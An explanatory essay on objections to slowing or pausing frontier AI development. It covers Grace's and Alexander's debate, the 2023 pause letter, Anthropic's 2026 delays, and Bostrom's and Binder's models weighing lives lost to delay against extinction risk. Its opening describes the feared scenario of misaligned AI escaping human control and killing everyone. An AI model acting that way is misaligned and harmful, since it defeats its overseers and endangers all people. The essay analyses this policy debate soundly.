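# Arguments against slowing AI development

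## What slowing AI means, and the main objections to it

Companies in the United States and China are trying to build artificial intelligence (AI) that matches or outperforms people at most kinds of mental work. Some researchers and company heads want to slow this work because they fear that such systems could escape human control and do great harm, in the worst case killing everyone. Many others think slowing it would be a mistake. Some of them find the danger far-fetched, but many take it seriously and argue that a slower pace would mean giving up too much, or would make the danger worse.

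Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled humans. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks to human survival, uses a stricter definition in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), which requires AGI to compete with the best humans at almost any task. Superintelligence means AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The frontier means the most capable AI systems at a given time and the work of building more capable ones. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend, and a system that pursues other goals is misaligned.

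The fear of catastrophe starts from how developers make AI systems. They repeatedly adjust an enormous number of internal connections in whatever direction improves performance, rather than writing out the system's behaviour line by line. The result is largely opaque to them, so they cannot simply look inside and check which goals it has acquired. The researcher Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, summarised the usual argument from there as saying that artificial agents more capable than people will not have acceptable values, will aggressively pursue whatever values they do have, and will sooner or later destroy humanity. She also cited survey results in which the median machine-learning researcher gave AI a 5 to 10 percent chance of causing human extinction. That figure is a record of researchers' beliefs in 2022, not a measurement of the risk.

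### What counts as slowing

A slowdown is any deliberate reduction in how fast frontier AI advances; company heads in 2026 tend to call it "pacing". A pause is a slowdown that stops some class of AI development for a time or until a condition is met. Grace counted three things as slowing AI. The first is less progress overall, for example if funding for AI fell. The second is moving effort away from work that leads more directly to dangerous systems, as when researchers and investors leave very large models for other projects. The third is halting some category of work until there is strong confidence that it is safe, which for some systems might mean forever.

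An objection can work against one form of slowing AI but not the others. Critics often say that regulators will regulate advanced AI badly because they do not understand it. Grace answered that ignorant rules slow industries every day, usually by accident. That is a fair answer if the aim is less progress overall. It does not work for a halt that ends when developers show that a system is safe, because someone has to judge their evidence. It also works poorly for moving effort to safer projects, since a clumsy rule may slow those projects first.

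Delaying development is also different from delaying release. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, did both in 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, it delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model, and paused the general release of new ones. Pre-training is the stage in which a language model acquires its basic abilities, so delaying it delays those abilities. When only the release is delayed, the company still has the model and can use it to help build its successor. Anthropic has therefore added a 14-day wait before it lets a new frontier model help improve future ones.

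Slowing AI development does not take away the systems people already use. The Future of Life Institute made the same point about the pause it wanted in 2023, which would have covered the training of larger models but not systems already on the market. The benefits lost to a halt in training are therefore the improvements that fail to arrive, not the whole value of AI. A halt may also not stop all progress. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued during its delay, as UA.News reported in *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), and will make up some of the lost time.

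### One company's pause and everybody's

A slowdown is unilateral if one company or country slows down alone, and coordinated if it does so together with its rivals. In the August 2022 Astral Codex Ten post *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* (also titled "Why Not Slow AI Progress?"), the blogger Scott Alexander asked whether readers would prefer that OpenAI gets superintelligence in 2040, Facebook (now Meta) gets it in 2044, or China gets it in 2048. He said the dates were made up, but they can be used to illustrate the difference between the two kinds of slowdown. Suppose that a pause delays whoever pauses by exactly its own length, and that nobody else changes pace in response.

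| Who pauses, and for how long | OpenAI | Facebook | China | First to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2040 | 2044 | 2048 | OpenAI, 2040 |
| OpenAI alone, six years | 2046 | 2044 | 2048 | Facebook, 2044 |
| Both American companies, six years | 2046 | 2050 | 2048 | OpenAI, 2046 |
| Both American companies, ten years | 2050 | 2054 | 2048 | China, 2048 |
| All three, ten years | 2050 | 2054 | 2058 | OpenAI, 2050 |

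Alexander objects that if OpenAI pauses alone for six years, the world gains only four, and superintelligence then comes from Facebook, whose head, Mark Zuckerberg, had called warnings about existential risk irresponsible. This is a serious objection to a unilateral pause, but it doesn't apply if OpenAI, Facebook and China all pause together, because the order of arrival and the gaps between them stay the same. Even a purely American pause keeps OpenAI in first place as long as it is shorter than OpenAI's eight-year lead over China, though a six-year pause would cut that lead to two years and put China ahead of Facebook. The objection is also weaker if the gaps are long. Alexander allowed that the real dates might be 2030 and 2060, in which case thirty more years of alignment research could justify accepting a less careful builder.

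To reject the coordinated pause, a critic needs another objection, such as that China would never agree, or would agree and cheat. When Alexander told people who work on AI policy that a deal with China sounded really hard, they asked whether it was harder than solving alignment, and he conceded the point. Grace added that if only fear of China keeps the United States from acting, then China is very well placed to propose that both slow down. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought such an agreement could prove harder than the Cold War's nuclear arms treaties. That may well be right, but the difficulty of an agreement affects whether a coordinated slowdown will happen and gives no reason to think that one would do harm.

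### How the list of objections grew

Alexander's readers asked him most often about AI safety why people who fear AI do not fight the AI companies, as environmentalists fight oil companies. He replied that people worried about safety had helped to found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Shaming these companies, he argued, would hurt those most open to safety arguments and give the lead to others who cared less, and American regulation would not bind China. He also thought an open fight would end a useful alliance, in which the companies paid for safety teams and gave them access to the newest models. Most AI researchers were neutral or friendly towards safety work, and Alexander worried that they might come to see its advocates the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists.

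He objected to hostility toward AI companies, not to every kind of slowing. He was willing to accept, with some distaste, rules that would let only three large companies research AGI, and only slowly. He also thought government-backed safety standards and limits on training data could be useful.

In December 2022, Grace replied to Alexander's post, which she reduced to three objections (the careful side loses an arms race, worldwide coordination is too hard, and campaigning for a slowdown betrays friends in the companies). She added seven more that she had heard in conversation. Some people thought slowing down was futile, because it would only postpone the same death by a few years, or because nobody could persuade enough of humanity when even AI professors were hard to persuade. Others said that without powerful AI humanity would die when the Sun consumes the Earth, or that advanced AI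 might remove more risk from other sources than it adds. Some objected that regulators are ignorant, or that people who refuse to work on capabilities lose both knowledge useful for alignment and influence inside the companies. Others argued that fast progress is safer, because it is smoother or because safety research works best just before dangerous systems arrive.

Grace answered the objection that restraint is unheard of by listing technologies that societies have held back out of caution or ethics, including human cloning, nuclear energy and much medical research. In one of her examples, US regulators barred human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. The example shows that restraint happens, but it also supports her opponents' point that restraint can do harm. She answered the objection that a short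 delay is worthless by arguing that one year gives humanity eight billion extra person-years, only a small fraction of which has to go to something useful, and that politics and public opinion can change a good deal in that time.

Grace was much more cautious about the claim that speed is safer. She found the reasons for it plausible but knew of no decisive analysis, and she thought nearly all of them could favour either side, so her essay left these objections largely unrefuted. She also built some simple games to test whether racing is worthwhile. She concluded by tentatively favouring slowing down, and was more confident that people had dismissed the idea without enough thought.

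Three months later, in the letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the Future of Life Institute called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors", and governments were to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety protocols for independent auditors to enforce. More than 31,000 people have signed the letter.

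This was a coordinated pause in development that left existing products in use, so Alexander's worry about handing the lead to Facebook does not apply to it as drafted. To people who worried about other countries, the institute replied that six months is too short for anyone to catch up. But the institute admitted that six months was also too short for the governance work it wanted, and hoped the pause would at least gather the political will for it. The laboratories kept training, and today's models are far beyond GPT-4.

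In July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies asked the US government for a way to slow AI if needed (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). In September, other major developers backed a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for slower frontier development (White, *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*). The American and Chinese governments have so far refused to slow AI through regulation (Nautilus, *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*).

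### Two families of objection

People can support slowing AI without supporting a pause. In an essay published the day he announced Anthropic's delay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that he believes companies can build it safely. In the same essay, he asked the industry to slow down enough to get through a dangerous period.

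His point about benefits is one of several objections that delay forfeits something good, such as cures, wealth, longer lives or protection against other threats to humanity. The first reason OpenAI gave for building superintelligence, in *Governance of superintelligence*, was that it expected this to lead to a much better world. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, still called it "imperative" to keep building smarter AI even as he asked for limits on superintelligence, according to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. People who object in this way can accept that waiting makes AI safer, but they think the lost benefits outweigh the added safety. To show this, they need to estimate how much good each year of delay forfeits and how much danger it removes.

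Amodei's point about authoritarian states belongs to the other family of objections, in which slowing raises the risk that its supporters want to lower. A less careful builder may take the lead, or safety researchers may lack capable models to study. Unused computing power and better algorithms may also build up during a pause (an overhang) and allow a sudden jump when it ends. These objections don't depend on the benefits of AI. If one of them is right, slowing is a mistake even for someone who cares only about avoiding catastrophe. Anyone who makes such an objection has to show that the mechanism would operate under the particular slowdown proposed.

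The objection that attempts to slow AI would simply fail fits neither family. If nobody can persuade enough people, that is a reason not to bother, but it doesn't imply that trying would do harm unless a failed attempt leaves matters worse than no attempt. Steven Byrnes, whom Grace quotes, for example, expected efforts to regulate AGI research to fail and, in the process, to make AI researchers see the safety community as enemies and Luddites.

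For every objection in either family, it helps to ask what AI would be slower than, who would slow it, and for how long. The baseline isn't obvious, because AI now speeds up its own development. In November 2026 the evaluation nonprofit METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, The Straits Times reported. Cutting that pace in half would bring it back to roughly what it would be without the help, so "half speed" is a smaller sacrifice than it sounds. Alexander's dates give three different winners depending on who slows down.

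Proposals differ most in length. Anthropic's waiting period before a new model may be used to improve others is 14 days, and its training delay is at least six weeks. Nautilus describes a plan by more than two dozen researchers for a stop of about ten years, which manufacturers would enforce by making only chips that run existing models and cannot practically train new ones. The Future of Life Institute asked in 2025 for a prohibition on superintelligence with no end date, to last until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. The number of lives lost to delay may seem an overwhelming objection to a ten-year stop but a trivial one to a six-week delay. Length also matters to the fear that AI research, once halted, would never restart, which Grace found so strange that she could hardly argue with it. That fear is hard to take seriously as an objection to a six-month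 pause, but a prohibition that ends only with consensus could last as long as scientists disagree.

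## Lives and benefits lost to delay

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, uses a figure of about 170,000 deaths a day. Most are from old age and disease. If advanced AI would one day prevent many of these deaths, each day of delay means the loss of people it would have saved, and anyone who wants to slow it down has to count them. At that rate, about 7 million people die during a six-week delay like Anthropic's, and about 620 million during a ten-year stop.

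About 170,000 people die every day, but a one-day delay in AI development would cause that many deaths only if AI would eventually prevent every death. If AI would eventually prevent a tenth of deaths, and the delay moves every later step back by a day, the world loses one day of prevention at the full rate, or 17,000 lives, however slowly the treatments spread. The loss also depends on how many years each person would have gained. A drug that gives a cancer patient one more year and a therapy that makes an old man twenty again both count as one life saved, though the therapy adds far more years.

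### How much medicine depends on the frontier

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei forecast that AI would compress a century of scientific progress into a decade. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, describes this idea as central to Amodei's vision of what a "country of geniuses in a data center" would do for the world. Amodei uses that phrase for the AI he expects once systems can improve their own successors, perhaps as soon as late 2026 or a few years later. The decade would start only then, so drugs and biological discoveries from present models are at most weak evidence for or against the forecast.

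Bostrom expects superintelligence to cure all diseases and reverse ageing, but he doubts that AI just short of AGI would lower death rates quickly. Many medical innovations have to pass long clinical trials and then need more time to reach a large part of the world.

Delay can still harm patients when drug trials are slow. If an AI system would design a drug in 2030 that reaches patients in 2040, a two-year pause moves those dates to 2032 and 2042, and two years' worth of patients miss the drug. The pause does no harm only if something else is already holding the drug up. Suppose hospitals and regulators can test fifty new drugs a year and AI already supplies eighty good candidates. A better model would then mostly lengthen the queue, and pausing its training would cause no deaths until the queue ran out. A better model might still help, though, by picking candidates that are less likely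 to fail.

A pause in training leaves existing models in use, so the only lives lost are those that more capable models would have saved. Bostrom's paper doesn't give enough information to calculate that number, because it doesn't estimate separately how many of the 170,000 daily deaths present AI, somewhat better AI and superintelligence would prevent. His calculation attributes the whole gain to superintelligence. On that assumption, the number of lives lost to a slowdown depends on how long it delays superintelligence. Anthropic's smaller-scale research will recover part of the time lost in its six-week pause, so even if the company were certain to reach superintelligence first, the toll would be less than six weeks of deaths.

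### Surgery or Russian roulette

Some critics of AI development compare it to Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks the comparison is wrong because it assumes that people who refuse to play are safe. He instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Without an operation, she can expect to live for some months, with a small but rising daily risk of death. Surgery might kill her, but if it succeeds, she will have many more years in better health. Whether and when to operate depends partly on how much risk she can tolerate and whether a more skilful surgeon is likely to become available.

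He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average, because world life expectancy at birth is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30. He assumes that people would die after a successful launch at the rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, about 0.07 percent a year. Someone whose risk stayed at that level would live about 1,400 more years on average, because life expectancy at a constant death rate is one divided by the rate.

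Let x be the probability that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching gives an expected (1 − x) × 1,400 years and never launching gives 40, so launching wins as long as x is below about 97 percent. The general condition allows for a change in the quality of life:

x < 1 − (q0 · m1) / (q1 · m0)

Here m0 and m1 are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q0 and q1 are the quality of a year of life before and after. The condition compares q0/m0, the value of an average remaining life without superintelligence, with q1/m1, its value after a launch that works. Bostrom gives these ceilings on the risk:

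| Expected years left, without and with superintelligence | Same quality of life | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 and 1,400 | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 40 and 60 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

The lower row is more surprising because it doesn't depend on a cure for ageing. If only expected years of life mattered, twenty extra years for everyone would offset a one-in-three chance of immediate extinction. But the highest acceptable risk depends heavily on the size of the promised gain. If superintelligence added only one year to the 40, that limit would be 2.4 percent by the same formula.

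Several people who discussed the paper online read the 97 percent as a risk that Bostrom considers acceptable. He replied that this was misleading. The calculation is meant to show only that, under the stated assumptions, launching raises life expectancy at any risk up to that level. It doesn't account for who gets the extra years or whether the thousandth year is worth as much as the fiftieth. It also compares launching now with never launching, so it is an argument against a permanent ban, or a prohibition that might become permanent, but it doesn't settle whether to wait ten years.

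### How long it pays to wait

To study delay, Bostrom adds a clock. The risk of catastrophe starts at some level p0 and falls by a fixed percentage each year as safety research advances. In the meantime people keep dying at the old rate of one in 40 a year. If the launch comes after t years, expected years of life are

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t)) / m0 + e^(−m0·t) · (1 − p0·e^(−r·t)) / m1

where r is the continuous rate of safety progress (0.105 for a 10 percent yearly reduction in risk). The first part counts the years people live before the launch. The second is the chance of still being alive when it comes, times the chance that it goes well, times the 1,400 years that follow.

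Take an initial risk of 20 percent that falls by a tenth each year. One year of waiting lowers it to 18 percent, and two percentage points of 1,400 years is a gain of 28 years. But each person also has a 2.5 percent chance of dying during that year and missing the launch, which costs about 28 years too. The two almost cancel, and the best delay comes out at 8.1 months. These are some of the other results:

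| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | At once | At once | At once | At once | Never |
| 1% | At once | At once | At once | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | At once | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

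The best policy includes a long delay only when the initial risk is high and safety research progresses at a moderate or slow pace. A long delay is unnecessary if research quickly makes the technology safe, and it achieves little if research barely progresses. With no progress at all, the only choice is whether to launch immediately or never, so the best policy changes from launching immediately at 80 percent risk to never launching at 99 percent.

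An early launch in this table can still be dangerous. Under the formula, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to (m0 − m1) / (m0 + r). That threshold is 3.4 percent if safety progress is 50 percent a year, 18.6 percent if it is 10 percent a year, and 69 percent if it is 1 percent a year. At the slowest rate, someone who starts from an 80 percent risk waits 14.3 years and then launches with a 69 percent chance of killing everybody, because each further year of waiting would lose more expected life than it saved.

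A lot therefore depends on how fast safety research reduces the risk, which no one has measured. Bostrom assumes a range of rates and works out what follows from each. In later versions of the model, he lets the rate change over time and concludes that the best time to pause is after AGI exists but before it is fully deployed.

The model's assumption about death rates is weaker than it looks. It gives everyone a one-in-forty risk of dying each year, so that remaining life averages 40 years. At that rate, 200 million of the world's eight billion people, or 2.5 percent, would die in the first year. The actual number is about 62 million (170,000 a day), or just under 0.8 percent. The 40-year average is about right, but the model places deaths much too early, because most people's risk of dying is low for decades and then climbs steeply.

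This makes short delays look about three times as harmful as they are. In the example with a 20 percent risk falling by a tenth each year, if the death rate is 0.8 percent, the first year of waiting still gains 28 years of expected life but loses only about 9. The same rule then puts the launch about eleven years away instead of eight months, when the risk has fallen to roughly 6 percent. The true wait would be somewhat shorter, because today's population will age and its death rate will rise. For very long waits, the model understates the harm, since it implies that 8 percent of the people now alive would survive after a century, when in reality almost none would.

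### Discounting, risk aversion and the worst-off

Many people care less about a benefit the further off it is. Bostrom tries a discount rate of 3 percent a year in the go/no-go choice. At that rate, an expected 1,400 years of life count as about 33, and an expected 40 count as about 18. The highest risk worth running therefore falls from 97 percent to about 44 percent.

He then supposes that a year of life after a successful launch would be twice as good as one now, which raises the ceiling again, to about 72 percent. Finally, he adds risk aversion, since few people would stake their lives on a coin toss to double the years they have left. Studies in health economics suggest how strongly people prefer the years they are sure of. With a typical value from those studies, doubling someone's total of discounted good years makes that total only about 1.67 times as valuable, which lowers the ceiling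 to about 61 percent. Each column in the next table keeps the assumptions of the one before it.

| Initial risk and yearly fall in risk | No discounting | 3% discount rate | Life also twice as good | Risk aversion added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, falling 10% | 8.1 months | 2.6 years | At once | 1.1 years |
| 50%, not falling | At once | Never | At once | At once |
| 50%, falling 1% | At once | 29.1 years | At once | 4.4 years |
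| 50%, falling 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 80%, falling 1% | 14.3 years | 75.8 years | 27.1 years | 31.7 years |
| 80%, falling 50% | 4.6 years | 4.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.2 years |

Bostrom concludes that these changes move the best launch date in predictable directions without overturning the basic result, and that discounting rarely produces very long delays unless the rate is quite high. The rows with fast safety progress support this, but the rows with slow progress don't. At a 50 percent risk that falls by 1 percent a year, the best launch date moves from immediately to 29 years away and back again as the assumptions change, and the 3 percent discount rate involved is one he calls medium. Someone who expects slow safety progress can get very different launch dates from the model by changing how patient people are and how good life will be.

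However, even a very large benefit would not justify launching regardless of the risk. If life after the launch would be ten thousand times better than now, hardly anything would matter except surviving to reach it, which is a strong reason to wait until the launch is safer. With a 3 percent discount rate and safety progress of 10 percent a year, waiting is better whenever the risk is above about 34 percent, no matter how good life after the launch would be.

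All these results are averages over the whole population, and people's interests differ. A woman of 85 may not live to see a launch ten years from now, whereas her grandson almost certainly will. People who are ill, poor or miserable also have less to lose if the launch goes wrong, so Bostrom argues that they should generally prefer an earlier date than people who are healthy and comfortable. If policy gives extra weight to the worst off, as many theories of social welfare do, the best date for society is also earlier, though he does not estimate by how much.

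Whether to delay also depends on who counts as badly off. Priority goes to the old if being badly off means having few years left, and to the young, who would do better to wait, if it means having lived few years so far. Bostrom rejects the second standard with an example of two people, aged 10 and 20, who have a disease that will kill them both at 30. A single dose of a treatment would let whoever gets it live to 50. He finds it implausible that the ten-year-old has the stronger claim merely for having lived less time.

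A more serious challenge is the idea that about seventy years make a full life, so that dying earlier is a tragedy while living much longer adds little. On this view, the old would gain almost nothing from the extra years a launch could bring, while the young could lose decades, so the best launch date would be significantly later. Bostrom suspects that people find the idea attractive because old age now brings illness, loneliness and pain, which a successful launch is supposed to remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence that very old people value staying alive, even in poor health, but weaker evidence that they would value a nine-hundredth year or gamble a healthy population's lives to get it.

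### The 1,400 years

Online readers complained that 1,400 years was an arbitrary figure. Bostrom agreed that he had picked it somewhat arbitrarily, to show that life expectancy can go up even at high levels of AI risk. He said his fuller models do not depend on the figure, and would not support an immediate launch in every ordinary case even if people could live for a billion years. He is right because of the discount rate. At 3 percent a year, 1,400 expected years count as 32.6 and an endless life counts as 33.3. Without discounting, the length of life after a launch matters a great deal, and the original 97 percent figure depends on it.

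A more basic assumption is that everyone gets the longer life. Treatments that restore youth could be expensive, or governments and companies that control superintelligence could keep them for a favoured few. If only half of the people alive received the 1,400 years and the rest kept their 40, average life expectancy after a successful launch would still be 720 years and the ceiling on risk would still be about 94 percent, but the people left out would have run a risk of death for nothing. Several readers also objected that death is not the worst thing that could happen. The simple model counts a failed launch as zero years of life and leaves out outcomes that people would rather die than live through, such as permanent servitude under whoever controls the technology. Any chance of such an outcome lowers the risk worth taking.

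How long people would live without AGI is just as uncertain. Bostrom accepts that progress against ageing without AGI would considerably weaken the case for hurrying. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 percent within five years, he says, it might make sense to wait 50 years for a much safer launch, because most people alive now could expect to live to see it. He tests such scenarios but does not estimate how likely they are. One reader found this strange, given how closely the paper examines the pace of safety research. Bostrom replied that longevity medicine has progressed slowly so far, and that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he took as one more reason to pause late if at all.

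The claim that greatly extending life requires superintelligence is probably the most testable part of the argument from lives lost. Most of the lives in question can be saved during a slowdown if somewhat better medical AI can greatly extend life without a frontier system that might kill everyone, but not if only superintelligence can overcome ageing.

### Whose survival counts

On a person-affecting view, what matters is how well life goes for people who exist or will exist anyway, not whether more people come to exist. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom explicitly takes a narrow version of this view that counts only people alive today, and he leaves the interests of future generations for later work. In a note at the start of the version he posted for discussion, he adds that this later work might never get done and asks readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

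Häggström found the restriction strange coming from Bostrom, whose earlier work did so much to make people care about the far future. He called it a kind of deniability clause because, he argued, readers will take away a case for rushing, and Bostrom can answer any objection by saying that he was only working out where one moral view leads. Critics of the paper online made much the same complaint, and one compared its outlook to that of a sociopath who will kill anyone to reach his goal.

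Bostrom replied to these readers that he would not defend the person-affecting view as correct all things considered, but thought it might be one part of a more plausible view. He said that philosophers normally work out what a position implies without endorsing it, and that voters and governments spend far more on people who are alive than on people who might live in future millennia. His defence of the method seems fair, and he could name three earlier papers in which he had worked mostly from the opposite perspective. Häggström's complaint applies more to the paper's wording than to its mathematics. The conclusion calls surgery the appropriate analogy without adding that this is true only if nobody but the living matters. The wording also differs between versions in one place. The working paper on Bostrom's website calls it "clear" that people's life expectancy is higher if superintelligence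 comes reasonably soon, while the version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he posted for discussion calls it "plausible".

A deeper problem is that the models measure only how long people live and how good their lives are, and people alive today want other things too. This objection doesn't require any concern for people who may never be born, only for the wishes of those who exist. Häggström cares what happens to later generations, and since he exists, his wishes ought to count in a calculation about existing people. He thinks an ordinary person offered a thousand years of life in return for a chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 would find the question crazy and wouldn't accept even a 1 percent risk. He gives no survey to support this, and people's answers to such an odd question might not mean much. But it is hard to believe that most parents don't care whether their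 children outlive them.

Bostrom does consider that living people care about one another. A grandmother may want a later launch for her grandson's sake, while he may want an earlier one for hers, and Bostrom expects these wishes to cancel out on the whole. That may be true within families, but the wish for humanity to survive has no opposite wish to offset it.

Even a modest preference for humanity's survival can justify a much longer wait, because expected life changes slowly around the best launch date. In the earlier example, the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, with the model's own death rate. Launching after 8.1 months gives an average of about 1,121 years of life and an 18.6 percent chance that everyone dies. Waiting five years gives about 1,094 years and cuts that chance to 11.8 percent. People willing to give up a tenth of their own expected years to make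 humanity's survival more likely would wait nearly eleven years, until the risk was about 6 percent.

Another reader pointed out that, because the simple model averages over outcomes, it treats a 97 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to certainly killing 97 percent of people so that the other 3 percent can live for 1,400 years. Bostrom allows for this in a footnote, where he says that the probability of doom could also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. Nearly everybody would find such a killing monstrous. Yet for anyone who cares whether humanity goes on, the gamble is worse, because 3 percent of the population could have descendants, whereas extinction would leave none. Bostrom replied that killing people by lottery may differ morally from allowing a technology to advance, and that the lottery would leave its winners and losers with very unequal lives.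 These are good reasons to think the lottery is worse than the model implies, but also to doubt that life expectancy alone is enough to decide whether to launch.

### Consent

Häggström objects that the paper does not discuss consent. A heart patient decides about her own operation, but superintelligence could kill people who never agreed to take the risk. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes the most momentous step in human history. He does not ask for unanimous agreement because that would amount to a complete ban, which even he finds somewhat excessive.

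Supporters of speed can answer that people don't consent to delay either. A dying man has not agreed to wait ten years for a treatment. In the discussion of the paper, one reader argued that a government that forcibly blocks a cure harms the people who die without it, much as someone holding a gun to a surgeon's head would harm the patient. Another replied that the disease kills them. On this view, people have no right to discoveries that scientists might have made, just as a researcher who retires a year too early does not injure her future patients.

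The surgeon comparison is the better one if the cure already exists and the government keeps it from patients. With superintelligence, the supposed cure doesn't exist yet, and nobody can build it without endangering everyone else. Anyone who thinks causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one should therefore give more weight to deaths from a failed launch than to the same number from old age, but both count equally in the model.

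Asking people what they want would at least replace guesses. It would not remove the conflict Bostrom describes, in which the old and the sick have the most to gain from an early launch. They could easily be outvoted by people with decades left to live.

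## Delay, future generations and other threats to humanity

Even a worldwide vote would leave out everyone who might be born later. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many lives would be lost by delaying technology if possible future people count as much as the living. He imagined that an advanced civilisation would settle the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that contains our own, and use its roughly 10^13 stars to power computers that run human minds. He assumed that each star could power 10^42 operations per second and that each mind would need 10^17, so the supercluster could support 10^38 minds at a time. If each mind lives for a century, a century of delay loses 10^38 lives. Bostrom gives the loss per second as about 10^29, though dividing 10^38 by the three billion seconds in a century gives about 3 × 10^28. If people remain biological, with ten billion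 around each star, the loss is still more than ten trillion lives a second.

Bostrom thought that utilitarians who count future people should put safety far ahead of speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny part of the future, while extinction loses all of it. If the future lasts a billion years, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years. The person-affecting view gives more reason to hurry, and Bostrom worked out that case in 2026.

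However, the figure of ten million years holds only if nothing else destroys humanity in the meantime. If other causes carry a 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year, about ten years of delay would cancel the percentage point of safety gained by waiting. So even someone who cares only about the distant future can have a reason to hurry, if AI would remove those other dangers.

Critch and Krueger (2020) suggest in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* that safe and powerful AI could automate many of the measures that prevent other catastrophes. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom expects an aligned superintelligence to help governments avoid war and to counter new bioweapons. He also expects the danger from technologies other than AI to grow.

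### A rule for when to launch

Background risk is the yearly chance of death or catastrophe from causes that successful advanced AI might remove. Transition risk is the one-off chance that the arrival of superintelligence itself causes catastrophe. Binder's 2021 model weighs one against the other. Call the background risk h and the transition risk p. If humanity launches superintelligence after t years, it reaches a good future only if it survives the wait and the launch then goes well:

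chance of success = e^(−h·t) · (1 − p(t))

Safety research lowers p over time, but every year of waiting is another year of exposure to h. It pays to wait as long as safety, 1 − p, improves by a larger percentage each year than h. If p falls at a constant rate g, the best moment to launch comes when

p = h / (g + h)

Suppose that p starts at 20 percent and halves every ten years, which makes g about 0.069. The first year of waiting lowers p by 1.3 percentage points. If h is 0.1 percent a year, the loss from h that year is less than a tenth of a point, so waiting is better. It stays better for about 38 years, until p is down to 1.4 percent. Waiting until then gives a 95 percent chance of success, compared with 80 percent for launching immediately. If h is 2.5 percent, the first year of waiting loses two points and gains only 1.3, so under the rule it is better to launch at once.

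| Yearly risk while waiting (h) | What it represents | Transition risk at which to launch | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 870,000 | Natural catastrophes, at most | 0.002% | 136 years |
| 0.1% | A common assumption about extinction | 1.4% | 38 years |
| 0.8% | The actual death rate of people alive today | 10.3% | 9.5 years |
| 2.5% | The death rate in Bostrom's 2026 model | 26.5% | None |

Much of the disagreement about delay is over what h should measure. For someone who wants humanity to survive, h is the chance of extinction, and deaths from old age don't count because other people are born. For someone who wants the people now alive to survive, h is their death rate. These two people can favor launch dates decades apart even if they agree on every fact about AI.

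Binder also considered leaders who care mainly about their own country or cause. A government that fears nuclear attack may put the risk of its own destruction at 1 percent a year, even if humanity would survive the war. In the same example, that government would launch AI after less than seven years, at a transition risk of 12.6 percent. That is about 31 years too early for humanity as a whole.

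### How dangerous it is to wait

Nobody knows how high the background risk is, but natural disasters contribute very little. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that the yearly chance of a natural catastrophe ending humanity is below one in 870,000, based on the record of past disasters and on how long other mammal species last. Any much larger risk has to come from things people do, such as building nuclear weapons or engineering pathogens. The paper's 0.1 percent figure for background risk is an assumption the economist Nicholas Stern made in 2007, not a measurement.

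Humanity's survival so far doesn't establish how high the risk is either. If the risk had been 1 percent a year since 1949, when nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, humanity would still have had a 46 percent chance of surviving until now. Survival is therefore weak evidence against a risk ten times as high as Stern's, and it is also compatible with a much lower one.

The figure also has to leave out many of the dangers people fear. For someone who cares only about humanity's long-term survival, h excludes even a nuclear war that killed a billion people, if the survivors could rebuild. It also excludes any danger that superintelligence can't remove, since humanity faces that danger whether the launch is early or late. If AI would remove only half of the 0.1 percent, the best wait in the example rises from 38 years to 48.

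But the background risk, h, may grow during the wait. A slowdown that covers only AI lets other dangerous technologies advance while postponing whatever protection AI would give against them. If h starts at 0.1 percent and doubles every ten years, the best wait falls from 38 years to about 19.

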